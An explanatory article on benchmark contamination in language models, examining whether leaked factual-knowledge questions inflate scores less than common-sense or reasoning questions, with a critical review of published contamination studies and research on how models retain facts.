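# Why benchmarks of specific factual knowledge may be inflated less by contamination than common-sense or reasoning benchmarks

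## What is benchmark contamination, and how is the inflation it causes measured?

Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test questions, or close copies of them, in a language model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Readers take this score as a measure of some ability, such as medical knowledge or arithmetic. If the training data included the questions and their answers, the model can get them right by recall, and its score overstates its ability. Inflation is the part of a score that exists only because of contamination.

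Even a little inflation can matter. According to *How Much are LLMs Contaminated?* (2024), a few percentage points on a popular question-answering benchmark could be worth tens of millions of dollars to an AI company, and the makers of closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 disclosed nothing about their training sets that would let outsiders check for contamination.

Leaks seem to inflate scores on some benchmarks more than others. In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) reported that models scored clearly higher on leaked questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, but only slightly higher on those from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. One proposed explanation is that a leak helps less on questions that require highly specific facts. But whether there is a real difference between the benchmarks depends a good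 deal on what leaked and how the gain was calculated.

### How test questions reach training data

Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, most of it from the public web. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Llama Series Models* (Li, 2023), an early single-author version of the study just mentioned, estimates that about 82% of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA models came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, or from a dataset derived from it. Anything on the web can end up in training data, and test questions are on the web for several reasons.

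Some benchmarks use material that was already on the web. Students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built HellaSwag from passages on the how-to site WikiHow and video captions, using the real continuation of each passage as the correct answer. A crawler that visits the WikiHow article therefore collects both the question and its answer, even though nobody leaked the benchmark.

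Other questions are not online until the benchmark is published. To avoid scraping problems from the web, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues hired people to write those in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). They then posted the full set on GitHub for other researchers to use. After a benchmark is published, copies appear on dataset-hosting sites and study pages, and they are hard to track down. The first release of MMLU came with a list of web pages for developers to exclude from training. Li and colleagues found that excluding those pages would have avoided 1.5% of the contaminated cases they detected, and that excluding the entire websites they came from would have avoided 21%.

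Contamination also varies in what leaks. In input-only contamination, the question appears in the training data without its answer. In input-and-label contamination, the correct answer (the "label") appears with it, though the wrong options of a multiple-choice question need not. The second type is more serious because the model can memorise the question and answer together. It can be hard to predict which type a benchmark will suffer. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that most of their MMLU questions came from PDFs or websites that kept questions and answers on separate pages, which ought to favour input-only leaks. But when Li and colleagues searched the web some years later, they found the answer alongside the question for about five in six of the contaminated items.

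### Three kinds of benchmark

A knowledge-dense benchmark consists mostly of questions that require particular facts that nobody could work out from the question itself. One question in MMLU is "How many chromosomes do all human somatic cells contain?" The answer is 46, but GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, chose 23, the number of chromosome pairs, with 97.5% confidence. TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, is a purer example than MMLU.

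A model can answer a question about a specific fact only if that fact was somewhere in its training data, so contamination has to be defined carefully for these questions. A biology textbook that gives the number of human chromosomes is a legitimate source of the knowledge being tested, not contamination. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, make roughly this distinction, counting a verbatim copy of the test question as contamination but saying that other sentences with the same fact probably should not count.

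A common-sense benchmark tests everyday expectations, or what Hendrycks and colleagues call "abilities that almost every child has". HellaSwag gives the start of a scene and four possible continuations. In one item, a bearded man talks to the camera and pulls faces. In the correct ending, he holds up a razor and starts shaving. A language model wrote the wrong endings, such as one where he eats food on a ladder and another where he scrubs the floor with a towel. People answer HellaSwag items correctly about 96% of the time. Other common-sense benchmarks include PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to.

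In a reasoning benchmark, the solver has to derive the answer in steps. In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many each person gets. Four batches make 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model of the time to write the final answer without any intermediate steps, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. MATH and AIME, both built from competition problems, are harder tests of the same kind.

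Many benchmarks mix questions that test factual knowledge with questions that test reasoning. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and its elementary mathematics section includes a question on how to find the number of five-player teams that 30 players will form, which requires division but no specialised fact. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) assembled ARC from 7,787 grade-school science questions written for human exams and described it as a test of both knowledge and reasoning. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) tried to clarify this mix by defining the types of knowledge and reasoning involved and having ten annotators label questions from ARC's harder half. Li and colleagues list ARC under common-sense reasoning, but elsewhere in the same paper they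 group it with MMLU as an academic test. The proposed explanation applies to individual questions, but most of the published numbers are for whole benchmarks, so a result on MMLU averages over questions that test recall, such as those on chromosome counts, and questions that test reasoning, such as the one about teams.

### Three ways to measure inflation

The method that needs the fewest resources works on a finished model. Researchers search the training data, or a stand-in such as Common Crawl if the data is private, for each test question. They then split the benchmark into a clean subset (questions not found) and a contaminated subset (questions found). The clean-contaminated gap is accuracy on the contaminated subset minus accuracy on the clean subset.

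Comparing subsets captures real leaks in real models, but as Singh and colleagues stress, it can only establish a correlation. Questions do not end up on the web at random. If dozens of sites repeat a question, it may concern a well-known topic that the model would have got right anyway. A question may also appear online without an answer because nobody could solve it, which is Li and colleagues' explanation for why models did worse on input-only contaminated MMLU questions than on clean ones. Sorting errors also tend to blur the difference between the subsets. A text search will usually miss a semantic duplicate, which is a training text that has the same meaning as a test question but different wording, and it may flag a mathematics problem because of a stock phrase. If nearly every question has leaked, too few clean ones remain for any comparison.

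Hendrycks and colleagues tested for memorisation without searching for the questions. A memorised question should be unusually predictable to the model, so they checked whether GPT-3 did better in subjects whose questions it found more predictable. If anything it did worse (the correlation was −0.43 when the prompt contained no worked examples), and they inferred that the model had not memorised their exact questions. That inference seems too strong, because the comparison had only 57 data points, one per subject, and a few leaked questions in each subject could easily have gone undetected.

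To test whether contamination causes higher scores, a researcher can train two copies of a model on the same data, add the test questions to one copy's data, and compare the results. Nothing else differs, so any gap beyond chance variation between training runs must come from the leaked questions. Running this experiment on large models is expensive. An extensive study of this type that Singh and colleagues review used models with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while the largest Llama 2 model has more than 500 times as many. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on an existing model, makes the experiment practical for bigger models. But it concentrates the test questions at the end of training, which is very different from including them on a web page among trillions of words. Neither method can measure how much contamination inflated the score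 of a particular model already on the market.

Retesting does not examine the training data, so it suits closed models. Researchers reword the questions, or write new ones of the same kind, and see whether the score falls. Retesting can also show how narrow the advantage from contamination was, and *ConStat* (2024) classifies contamination on this basis. Contamination is syntax-specific if the advantage disappears once the questions are reworded, sample-specific if it survives rewording but not new questions of the same kind, and benchmark-specific if it fails to carry over to other benchmarks for the same ability. Retesting alone cannot identify why a score fell. The new questions may be harder, so a fair test needs to run other models on both versions. Even then, a model might do badly on the new version because it learned the style of the old one, without having been trained on its questions.

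### From the gap to the whole score

The clean-contaminated gap is not the number of points by which a published score is too high. A published score averages over all the questions, and most of them may be clean. If p is the share of questions contaminated, then

whole-benchmark accuracy = (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × contaminated accuracy.

Subtracting clean accuracy from both sides leaves, on the left, what Singh and colleagues call the estimated performance gain: accuracy on the whole benchmark minus accuracy on its clean subset. On the right, the terms collapse to a product:

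estimated performance gain = share of questions contaminated × clean-contaminated gap.

Li reports that 805 of the 9,315 HellaSwag questions used to test Meta's Llama-2 70B were contaminated, or 8.6%. The model scored 77.26% on the clean questions and 83.48% on the contaminated ones, a gap of 6.2 points. If contamination caused the whole gap, it raised the overall score by about 0.5 points (6.2 × 0.086), from roughly 77.3% to 77.8%. If half of the questions had been contaminated, the same gap would have added 3.1 points.

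All of these inputs are uncertain. With only 805 contaminated questions, chance alone leaves the gap uncertain by nearly 3 points either way. An appendix table in Li's preprint also lists the same model at 88.5% on clean HellaSwag questions and 87.0% on those with input-and-label contamination, which would make the gap slightly negative. The figures used here illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence about the size of the effect. The share contaminated depends on when the developer collected the training data. Li and colleagues found 12.4% for HellaSwag when they searched web pages up to October 2023. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* publishes such percentages for many benchmarks and is updated with new Common Crawl releases.

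The estimated performance gain equals inflation only if, without the leak, the contaminated questions would have been exactly as hard for the model as the clean ones. If the model would have scored 80% on those 805 questions without a leak, for example, then only 3.5 of the 6.2 points come from contamination, and the whole score is inflated by 0.3 points.

Papers use "inflation" for both the gap and the estimated performance gain, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Li and colleagues give an "Acc. Inflation" of 7.29% for HellaSwag, which is a gap. Meta's own report, *Llama 2* (2023), gives 0.9 points for the 70B model on MMLU as a whole. That is the difference between the clean subset and the average expected from random samples of the benchmark, which is in effect an estimated performance gain. Because the two figures measure different things, they are not evidence that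 leaked common-sense questions help about eight times as much as leaked academic ones. Meta's results for the humanities part of MMLU, as Li and colleagues quote them, show a gap of 9.8 points, which is larger than the gap for HellaSwag.

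## Which finding suggested that knowledge questions gain less?

The idea comes from a comparison of MMLU and HellaSwag by Li and colleagues, first posted in October 2023 and published in final form in November 2024. Meta's Llama-2 70B scored 7.29 percentage points higher on leaked HellaSwag questions than on clean ones, but only 2.75 points higher on leaked MMLU questions. This difference could mean that leaks help less with knowledge than with common sense, but other results in the same paper make that doubtful. The results for the two benchmarks were also much closer when Meta checked the model against its actual training data.

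### How the researchers looked for leaks

Li and colleagues used the public web as a stand-in for private training data. They first combined each question and its correct answer into one piece of text. For example, one MMLU item is the incomplete sentence "The flaw in Anderson's ACT theory was that some considered it", and the correct option is that the theory was untestable. The researchers filled the blank with that option and left out the three wrong ones. If a question had no blank, they added the answer to the end.

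They then searched for this text with Bing and checked whether Common Crawl had archived the resulting pages. The check only required looking up web addresses in an index, so they did not have to store petabytes of text. Searching for all of MMLU cost about $110, including some trial runs.

A page counted as a match if it scored above 0.75 on the recall part of METEOR, a measure of sentence similarity. This score is roughly the share of words in the search text that also appear in the passage on the page. The researchers had found that exact matching missed too many copies, such as those with an extra phrase or a different form of a word. To limit false alarms, they penalised words that appeared in the wrong order and only considered passages up to twice as long as the search text. They also separated pages that had the answer from pages that had only the question.

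Such a match means that a crawler could have collected the page, not that a particular developer trained on it. For the Llama models, the researchers searched pages from 2017 to 2020, the period they took Meta's training data to cover. They did not know the dates for the other models, so they searched pages from 2017 to October 2023. The contaminated subset therefore differs between a Llama model and, for example, Mistral 7B.

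The researchers also included five worked examples in the prompts for MMLU and the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, but none in those for HellaSwag and ARC. In every case, they took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The difference in prompts could affect how readily a model recalls a leaked item, so MMLU and HellaSwag differ in more than the type of question.

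### Contamination rates and gaps

The exam benchmarks had leaked the most. In the search up to October 2023, Li and colleagues found 45.8% of C-Eval's questions online, 29.1% of MMLU's and 28.7% of those in ARC's harder half. They attributed these high rates to how widely people share and discuss exam questions. The rates for common-sense benchmarks were lower, at 12.4% for HellaSwag, 1.6% for CommonsenseQA and 1.1% for WinoGrande, whose questions people wrote from scratch.

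Those last two rates amount to 14 and 20 questions, too few to compare scores usefully. HellaSwag is therefore the only clear common-sense benchmark for which the paper measures a gap. ARC could count as a second, but it also tests knowledge.

The table shows the clean-contaminated gap, in percentage points, for questions that leaked with their answers. It covers six of the 15 models, including all five the researchers tested on C-Eval.

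| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | +2.75 | +7.29 | +11.12 | not reported |
| Llama-2 7B | +2.70 | +4.36 | +3.64 | +2.29 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.38 | −2.07 | +10.49 | −1.08 |
| Yi 6B | +0.70 | −0.11 | +6.20 | +13.99 |
| Qwen 7B | +0.40 | +0.33 | +3.27 | +6.70 |
| Baichuan2 7B | −1.03 | −2.54 | −0.56 | +3.79 |

Across all 15 models, the MMLU gap ranges from −2.1 to +2.75 points and averages 0.2, compared with averages of 3.0 points for HellaSwag and 4.9 for ARC. Taken alone, these averages would suggest that leaks barely affect MMLU.

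The samples are small, however. For the Llama models, the narrower search flagged 8.3% of HellaSwag and 9.7% of MMLU, very roughly 1,000 questions in each. Llama-2 70B's two gaps differ by 4.5 points, but with samples of that size, chance alone makes the difference uncertain by about 4 points either way, so it is barely distinguishable from noise.

The ARC gap is even weaker evidence. The seven base Llama models (those without extra training for chat) all have accuracies on leaked ARC questions that are multiples of 1/60, such as 34/60 for Llama-2 70B, which suggests there were only about 60 such questions. Chance could easily move a score on 60 questions by 12 points, more than the 11-point gap.

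### Results that do not fit the pattern

C-Eval is the hardest benchmark to reconcile with the idea that knowledge questions gain less. Like MMLU, it consists of exam questions from many subjects, yet it produced the largest gap that Li and colleagues highlight. Yi 6B scored 67.2% on the clean questions and 81.2% on those that had leaked with their answers. With 547 leaked questions in the sample, that 14-point gap is far too big to be chance. Yi gained nothing on HellaSwag, and Qwen 7B and Baichuan2 7B also had larger gaps on C-Eval than on HellaSwag, so all three models show the opposite of the supposed pattern.

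The leaked C-Eval questions may simply have been easier. If so, they should also have helped Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, which the researchers describe as purely English, but one gained 2.3 points and the other lost 1.1. This check is rough, and it is especially weak for Llama-2 7B, which scored 31% on the clean questions when guessing would give about 25%. Mistral 7B scored 47%, so it had more room to show a difference. However, Llama-2 70B, from the same mainly English series, tended to do better on C-Eval questions with closer matches online, so easier questions may explain some of the gap.

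The gain on MMLU, though small on average, also varied widely between subjects. Llama-2 70B scored 13.5 points higher on leaked humanities questions than on clean ones, nearly twice its gain on HellaSwag. The gap was +4.3 points in science and mathematics, −1.0 in the social sciences and −4.2 in the remaining subjects, which include medicine and business. Six of the seven base Llama models gained between 5 and 14 points in the humanities, and the seventh, the original LLaMA 7B, gained 0.5.

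The subject totals cannot show whether a greater reliance on specific facts explains why medicine differs from philosophy and law, because nobody sorted the individual questions by whether they required a specific fact. The negative gap of 4 points in medicine and business probably means that the leaked questions there were harder to begin with, since a leaked answer is unlikely to make a model perform that much worse.

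On HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, the gain from leaked questions appears almost entirely in the Llama models. Nine of the ten Llama models scored 3.3 to 8.7 points higher on leaked questions than on clean ones, while none of the five other models gained more than 0.3 points. Qwen had little room to improve because it already scored 91.5% on the clean questions, but Yi and Baichuan2 scored about 75%, close to Llama-2 70B's 77%, and showed no gain either. Perhaps their developers never trained on the pages that the search found.

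Even the Llama result depends on which table one reads. The preprint by Li and colleagues has an appendix of scores that the published paper leaves out, and in those scores the HellaSwag gap has the opposite sign for all seven base Llama models. Llama-2 7B, for example, gains 4.4 points in the published table and loses 4.6 in the appendix. The scores on clean questions also differ, so the answers may have been scored differently for the two tables. Oddly, the published table also shows Llama-2 13B beating the much larger Llama-2 70B by 5 points on clean HellaSwag questions. These numbers are a poor basis for a theory about knowledge and common sense.

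### The leaked questions were not equally hard

The clearest evidence that the subsets differ in difficulty comes from MMLU questions that leaked without their answers. All 15 models did worse on these than on clean questions, by 0.6 to 15.1 points. Llama-2 70B, for example, scored 56.7% on them and 68.8% on clean questions. Seeing a question in training without its answer should not make a model worse at it, so Li and colleagues suspect that these questions went unsolved online because they are harder.

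One example in the preprint, an accounting exam question from a Reddit thread whose title asks for assistance, fits this account. But the search method may have contributed too. The search text included the correct answer, so a page without the answer could usually score above 0.75 only if it made up less than about a quarter of the search text. This favours long questions with short answers, such as calculations that end in a single number, and language models of that period were often bad at those.

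If questions that leaked without answers can be 12 points harder than clean ones, questions that leaked with answers might also differ in difficulty. Suppose that without any leak, Llama-2 70B would have scored 5 points lower on the leaked MMLU questions than on the clean ones. Then the leak must have added 7.75 points to produce the observed gap of 2.75, which is slightly more than the whole HellaSwag gap. Differences in difficulty much smaller than 12 points could therefore reverse the ranking of the two benchmarks, and the study did not measure how large they were.

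In their preprint, Li and colleagues warned that leaked questions could raise scores even without answers, and wrote that Llama-2 13B did much better on such questions than on clean ones. The preprint's table shows that it did much worse, scoring 46.2% on them and 56.5% on clean questions. In the published version, they concluded instead that leaks without answers do not inflate scores. That is a reasonable summary of the table, although the difficulty of the leaked questions could be hiding a small benefit.

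### Meta's own figures

Meta searched the actual training data of its Llama 2 models, rather than a stand-in, and calculated what percentage of each test item's tokens (words or pieces of words) were in a long sequence that also appeared in that data. It called an item clean if this figure was below 20% and dirty if it was at least 80%. It concluded that contamination had raised scores on HellaSwag and on the humanities part of MMLU, and that the humanities gain had slightly raised the overall MMLU score.

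On HellaSwag, Llama-2 70B scored 80.0% on clean items and 92.2% on dirty ones, a gap of 12.2 points. On MMLU as a whole, it scored 68.0% and 78.2%, a gap of 10.2 points. The difference between these gaps could be due to chance. On MMLU's humanities questions alone, the gap was 23.6 points, almost twice HellaSwag's. A looser comparison, between clean items and all items with at least 20% overlap, gives gaps of 9.5 points for HellaSwag and 5.5 for MMLU. HellaSwag's gap is larger than MMLU's overall gap in both comparisons, but by a smaller ratio than the nearly three to one in the study based on web searches.

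Li and colleagues treated Meta's analysis as the ground truth and reported that their own results came very close to it. They give Meta's inflation figures as 7.42% for HellaSwag and 2.00% for MMLU, against their own 7.29% and 2.75%. But in Meta's table, 7.42 and 2.00 are z-statistics, not differences in accuracy. A z-statistic measures how many standard deviations a subset's score is from the score expected of a random sample of the same size, and it grows with the size of the subset. The researchers seem to have read the wrong column. The preprint gave Meta's MMLU figure as 7.87 points, and the published paper attributes a 9.8-point humanities gap to Meta. Both numbers are also z-statistics from the same table.

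The apparent agreement was the main evidence that searching the web finds the right questions, but with the correct column, Meta's MMLU gap is nearly four times as large as the one from the web search. The researchers also tested another detection method, Min-K, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to a text's least likely words to guess whether the model has seen the text. Min-K gave an inflation of 14.29% on HellaSwag and 11.54% on MMLU. The researchers treated the distance between these figures and the supposed ground truth as a weakness of Min-K, but the figures are nearer to Meta's real gaps of 12.2 and 10.2 points. This match does not prove that Min-K is accurate, because the method has its own bias: a model may be more likely to answer a question correctly when it assigns the text a high probability.

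Meta's gaps also don't measure the effect of leaks alone. For MMLU, Meta counted only matching sequences of about 50 tokens or more, so a short question could not be counted as dirty. The dirty questions were therefore longer than average and may have been easier or harder for other reasons. Still, Meta had the real training data, and its figures give no strong reason to think that leaked knowledge questions helped Llama-2 70B much less than leaked common-sense ones.

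### Where the factual explanation came from

Li and colleagues reported that models showed no consistent improvement on leaked MMLU questions, and said that the effect of leaks depends on the benchmark and the size of the model. They did not propose that questions about specific facts gain less from leaks. In discussing earlier work, they named the characteristics of the dataset and the nature of the training data as likely factors, but did not say which characteristics might protect MMLU. The documentation for their software, which Ecosyste.ms' *Contamination Detector for LLMs Evaluation* (2023) reproduces, lists the Llama-2 70B scores without explaining them.

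The explanation seems to have no identifiable first author. It is best treated as a conjecture that people proposed after seeing the pattern. It has some intuitive appeal and could work in several ways, but it did not come from an experiment comparing factual questions with other kinds.

The researchers cite earlier reports from model developers, but these do not settle the matter. GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean part of the common-sense benchmark PIQA than on the whole, while GPT-4 did about equally well on clean and contaminated questions from most academic exams. This difference fits the conjecture, but the results come from different models and different ways of detecting leaks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its next generation of models, estimates that contamination added more than 14 points to HellaSwag scores and gives no figure for MMLU. A gain of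 zero on MMLU would support the conjecture, but the missing figure does not show one, because Meta left out benchmarks for which the clean or contaminated set was too small or the estimates were erratic.

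## Why would a leaked factual question help a model less?

A leaked factual question might help a model less for three reasons. The model may have already learned the fact from many other texts, so the leaked copy adds nothing. Alternatively, the fact may be so rare that it appears only once or twice in the training data, which is too little for the model to store the answer in a form it can retrieve. Finally, the benefit may not carry over to other questions. Learning one country's capital does not help with another's, whereas common-sense and reasoning questions may share patterns, so that leaking some of them helps with the rest.

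These explanations concern different questions, and evidence for one can be evidence against another. They are easy to confuse because each seems to predict that leaks matter less for factual questions.

### A simple model of the gain

Suppose a question leaked with its answer. Let p be the model's chance of answering correctly without the leak, and let r be retention, the probability that it remembers the leaked answer and uses it when tested. If it does, it gets the question right. If it does not, it falls back on what it would have done anyway and is right with probability p. Its accuracy after the leak is therefore r + (1 − r)p, and subtracting p leaves

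gain on a leaked question = r(1 − p).

This formula is only an illustration. It assumes that a leak never makes a model worse, and that the model is equally likely to retain an answer whether or not it would have got the question right anyway. It shows that a gain can be small for two unrelated reasons.

Suppose a model correctly answers a question about a very common fact, such as the capital of France, 96% of the time without a leak. If r is 0.5, the leak adds 0.5 × 0.04, or 2 points. On a four-option question about an obscure fact, such as the date a particular dam collapsed, the model might be right 30% of the time, barely better than guessing. If r is 0.03, the leak adds 0.03 × 0.70, or 2.1 points. The first gain is small because the model already gets the question right almost every time, and the second is small because the model rarely benefits from the leak. If r were 0.5 for the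 obscure fact, the gain would be 35 points.

If leaked questions help little mainly because of redundancy, they should help more as facts become more obscure. If the main reason is weak retention, the gain should instead shrink towards zero for the most obscure facts. Both could contribute, in which case leaks would help most with moderately rare facts that the model partly knows. Researchers could sort leaked questions by how often their facts appear elsewhere in the training data to test these explanations.

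Redundancy with other texts cannot be the whole explanation, given the results from Li and colleagues. Llama-2 70B got about 28% of the leaked MMLU questions wrong, so it evidently had not learned those answers from the leak or from other texts. It also had less room to improve on HellaSwag than on MMLU, but the gap between its scores on leaked and clean questions was larger on HellaSwag.

If the clean and leaked questions were equally hard, r would be the gap divided by the share of clean questions that the model got wrong. That gives 0.09 for MMLU (2.75 divided by 31.2) and 0.32 for HellaSwag (7.29 divided by 23). Meta's own figures also imply a lower r for MMLU (0.32) than for HellaSwag (0.61). The subsets were probably not equally hard, and in the web-search study a low r may just mean that Meta never trained on the page. Still, if the two benchmarks really do differ, they more likely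 differ in retention than in redundancy.

### Facts the model already knows

How often a fact appears in the training data strongly affects whether a model knows it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) identified the main name in each question and in its answer, using questions from TriviaQA and a similar dataset, Natural Questions, and counted the training documents that contained both names. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

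That is roughly 10 points of accuracy for every tenfold increase in documents. At that rate, adding one document to 10 raises accuracy by about 0.4 points, while adding one to 10,000 has almost no effect. TriviaQA's facts often appeared in 100 to 100,000 documents, so an extra copy should hardly matter for a typical question.

However, a leaked question states the fact in exactly the form that the test uses, so it could help a model as much as many ordinary mentions. When Kandpal and colleagues checked one relevant document for each of 300 questions by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. In 2022, BLOOM still failed on a large share of the questions whose facts were in 10,000 documents, so redundancy was also far from complete. Newer models know more, which should make redundancy stronger for common facts. For rare facts, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language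 Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes failures that have persisted even as larger models improved on average.

Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people given the background text for Natural Questions did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test directly whether relevant documents improve a model's accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text. They then trained a second copy after deleting every document relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that originally had only a few, both models did badly and the difference was small.

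This result for rare facts favours weak retention, because a handful of relevant documents had taught the first model almost nothing. It may also be evidence that leaks helped little with these facts. A web page that reproduced a trivia question with its answer would normally contain both names, so the researchers would have deleted it with the other relevant documents. If leaked copies had been helping much with rare facts, deleting them should have lowered accuracy. But nobody counted how many of the deleted pages were leaks, and there may have been very few.

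### How many exposures a fact needs

Document counts are a poor guide to how many times a model must see a fact to learn it, since a page can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that this overcounting may be why studies of natural text find such slow learning. Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing facts and controlling how often each one appears.

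Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained a model with about 40 million parameters on a billion tokens of educational web text mixed with biographies of 20,000 invented people. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times, in varied wording. They then gave the model the start of a familiar sentence, such as one about a person's university, and checked whether it continued correctly. The model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. Recall climbed from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures.

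The number of exposures needed depends on how the model is trained. Lu and Zhang mainly studied less precise arithmetic, which takes less computation. They found that using 4-bit numbers raised the exposures needed by about half on this mixture, although the model's average prediction error on ordinary text rose by only 2%. Two models can therefore have almost the same average error, the usual measure of training progress, and still differ noticeably in how well they learn rare facts.

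*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* used multiple-choice questions, which are closer to MMLU's format, to test models with 360 million parameters on invented facts. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) also includes a figure of 1,000 exposures, but for a test of how much factual knowledge a model can hold in total. The test used invented biographies and models with up to half a billion parameters. The models stored about 1 bit of knowledge per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact, and about 2 bits after 1,000, which seemed to be their limit. These figures describe filling a model to capacity, so they do not mean that a model needs 1,000 exposures to learn any one fact.

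Allen-Zhu and Li also tested how well a model learns facts when they are surrounded by other text. They made seven-eighths of the training text describe a huge number of other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, but the amount of useful knowledge it stored fell by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, it stored slightly less than it had with 100 exposures and no distracting text. This loss did not occur when the other text repeated the biographies of the same thousand people. Starting every useful biography with a special marker, much as a domain name might identify a reliable website, also reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A leaked test question sits among an enormous amount of unrelated text, so experiments without such text probably underestimate how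 many exposures a model needs to learn it.

Part of the reason is that models forget between exposures. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked this step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took partly trained copies of OLMo, an open model, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued training them on its normal data with 120 invented passages added, including one about the government of Mars. They inserted some passages once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased. Throughout, they measured the probability the model assigned to the key phrase in sentences about each passage.

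The probability jumped after each exposure and then fell, quickly at first and then more slowly, losing about the same share of the original gain with each doubling of the time since the last exposure. Identical copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases but also faster forgetting, and by step 2,000 the probability was similar for both. The larger model gained more from each exposure, but models later in training gained no more than earlier ones.

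Chang and colleagues inferred a "learnability threshold" from the fitted curves. If the interval between exposures to a fact is too long, the model loses the gain from one exposure before the next, and it never learns the fact however long it trains. The threshold is a hypothesis, but it would explain why a fact that appears in only one or two places stays unlearned, and the same fading should affect leaked test questions. A single threshold doesn't explain every case, though. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a model with 1 billion parameters on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and little-known subjects, and found that it learned some facts that appeared no more than ten times and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times.

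All of this makes a low r for obscure facts plausible, at least in small models. But the explanation requires r to be lower for facts than for common-sense items with the same number of exposures. These experiments tested only facts, so they can't show whether it is.

A possible reason is that benchmarks record only whether the model ranked the right answer first. When GPT-3 got the chromosome question wrong with 97.5% confidence, the right answer had at most a 2.5% probability. To change the model's choice, a leak would have had to make the right answer about 39 times more likely relative to the wrong one. If a model gives the correct ending of a HellaSwag scene a probability of 45% and a wrong one 50%, a relative increase of just over a tenth is enough. A faint memory of the leaked text could therefore change the model's answer to the HellaSwag question but not to the chromosome question.

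However, this argument applies only when the model is confident in a wrong answer, which may not be the case for an obscure fact. If it has learned nothing about when the dam collapsed, it may assign about the same probability to all four dates, and then even weak memorization of the right one is enough for it to answer correctly. The argument is stronger for TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself and the right answer must be more probable than every alternative it might generate.

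### Larger models need fewer exposures

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones people now compare on benchmarks, and larger models can learn from far fewer exposures. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models to identify the right web page for a search query, which also requires storing arbitrary pairings. A model with 0.6 billion parameters ranked the correct page first for 67.4% of its training pairs after 16 exposures to each pair, while a model with 14 billion parameters reached 64.3% after two.

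Larger models also need fewer exposures to memorise text word for word. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found this trend in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Extrapolating well beyond those sizes, the paper suggests that a model with 70 billion parameters might need just two or three exposures. Reciting a passage from its opening words is different from answering a benchmark question, but the trend is consistent with the wider literature that *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews.

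Weak retention is therefore a better explanation for the small models in these experiments than for today's largest ones. As models grow, r should rise for a question that leaked a few times, and p should rise too, but mostly for facts common enough to learn from ordinary text. For obscure facts, r would then be high enough to matter while p stayed low, so leaks could help more with these facts than with anything else in the benchmark.

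### Reciting an answer and using a fact

A model may have difficulty retrieving even a fact it has memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, gave 100,000 invented people one six-sentence biography each and trained a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies for 540 passes. The model could then recite them almost perfectly. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as which company a person worked for, and tested it on the other half, whose biographies also contained the answers. It answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly.

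The problem was the lack of variety. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. To find out why, the researchers examined the model's internal activity. With a single biography per person, they could hardly predict a person's employer from that activity until the text reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding sentences, so a question that gave only the person's name did not lead the model to recall it. With five shuffled biographies, they could predict nearly every attribute as soon as the person's name appeared.

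*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) similarly found that models trained on repeated statements of a fact were worse than models trained on varied examples at applying the fact or combining it with others.

This mostly explains why a model fails to learn obscure facts from ordinary sources, where each fact is likely to appear in only one wording. It is weaker evidence that a model retains leaked questions poorly, because a leaked question already has the wording of the test and the model only has to recite the answer. In the experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, full fine-tuning gave near-perfect accuracy on the questions that the model had trained on, but the model still failed on questions about everyone else. Poor extraction thus keeps p low without doing much to lower r, so a verbatim leak can add more.

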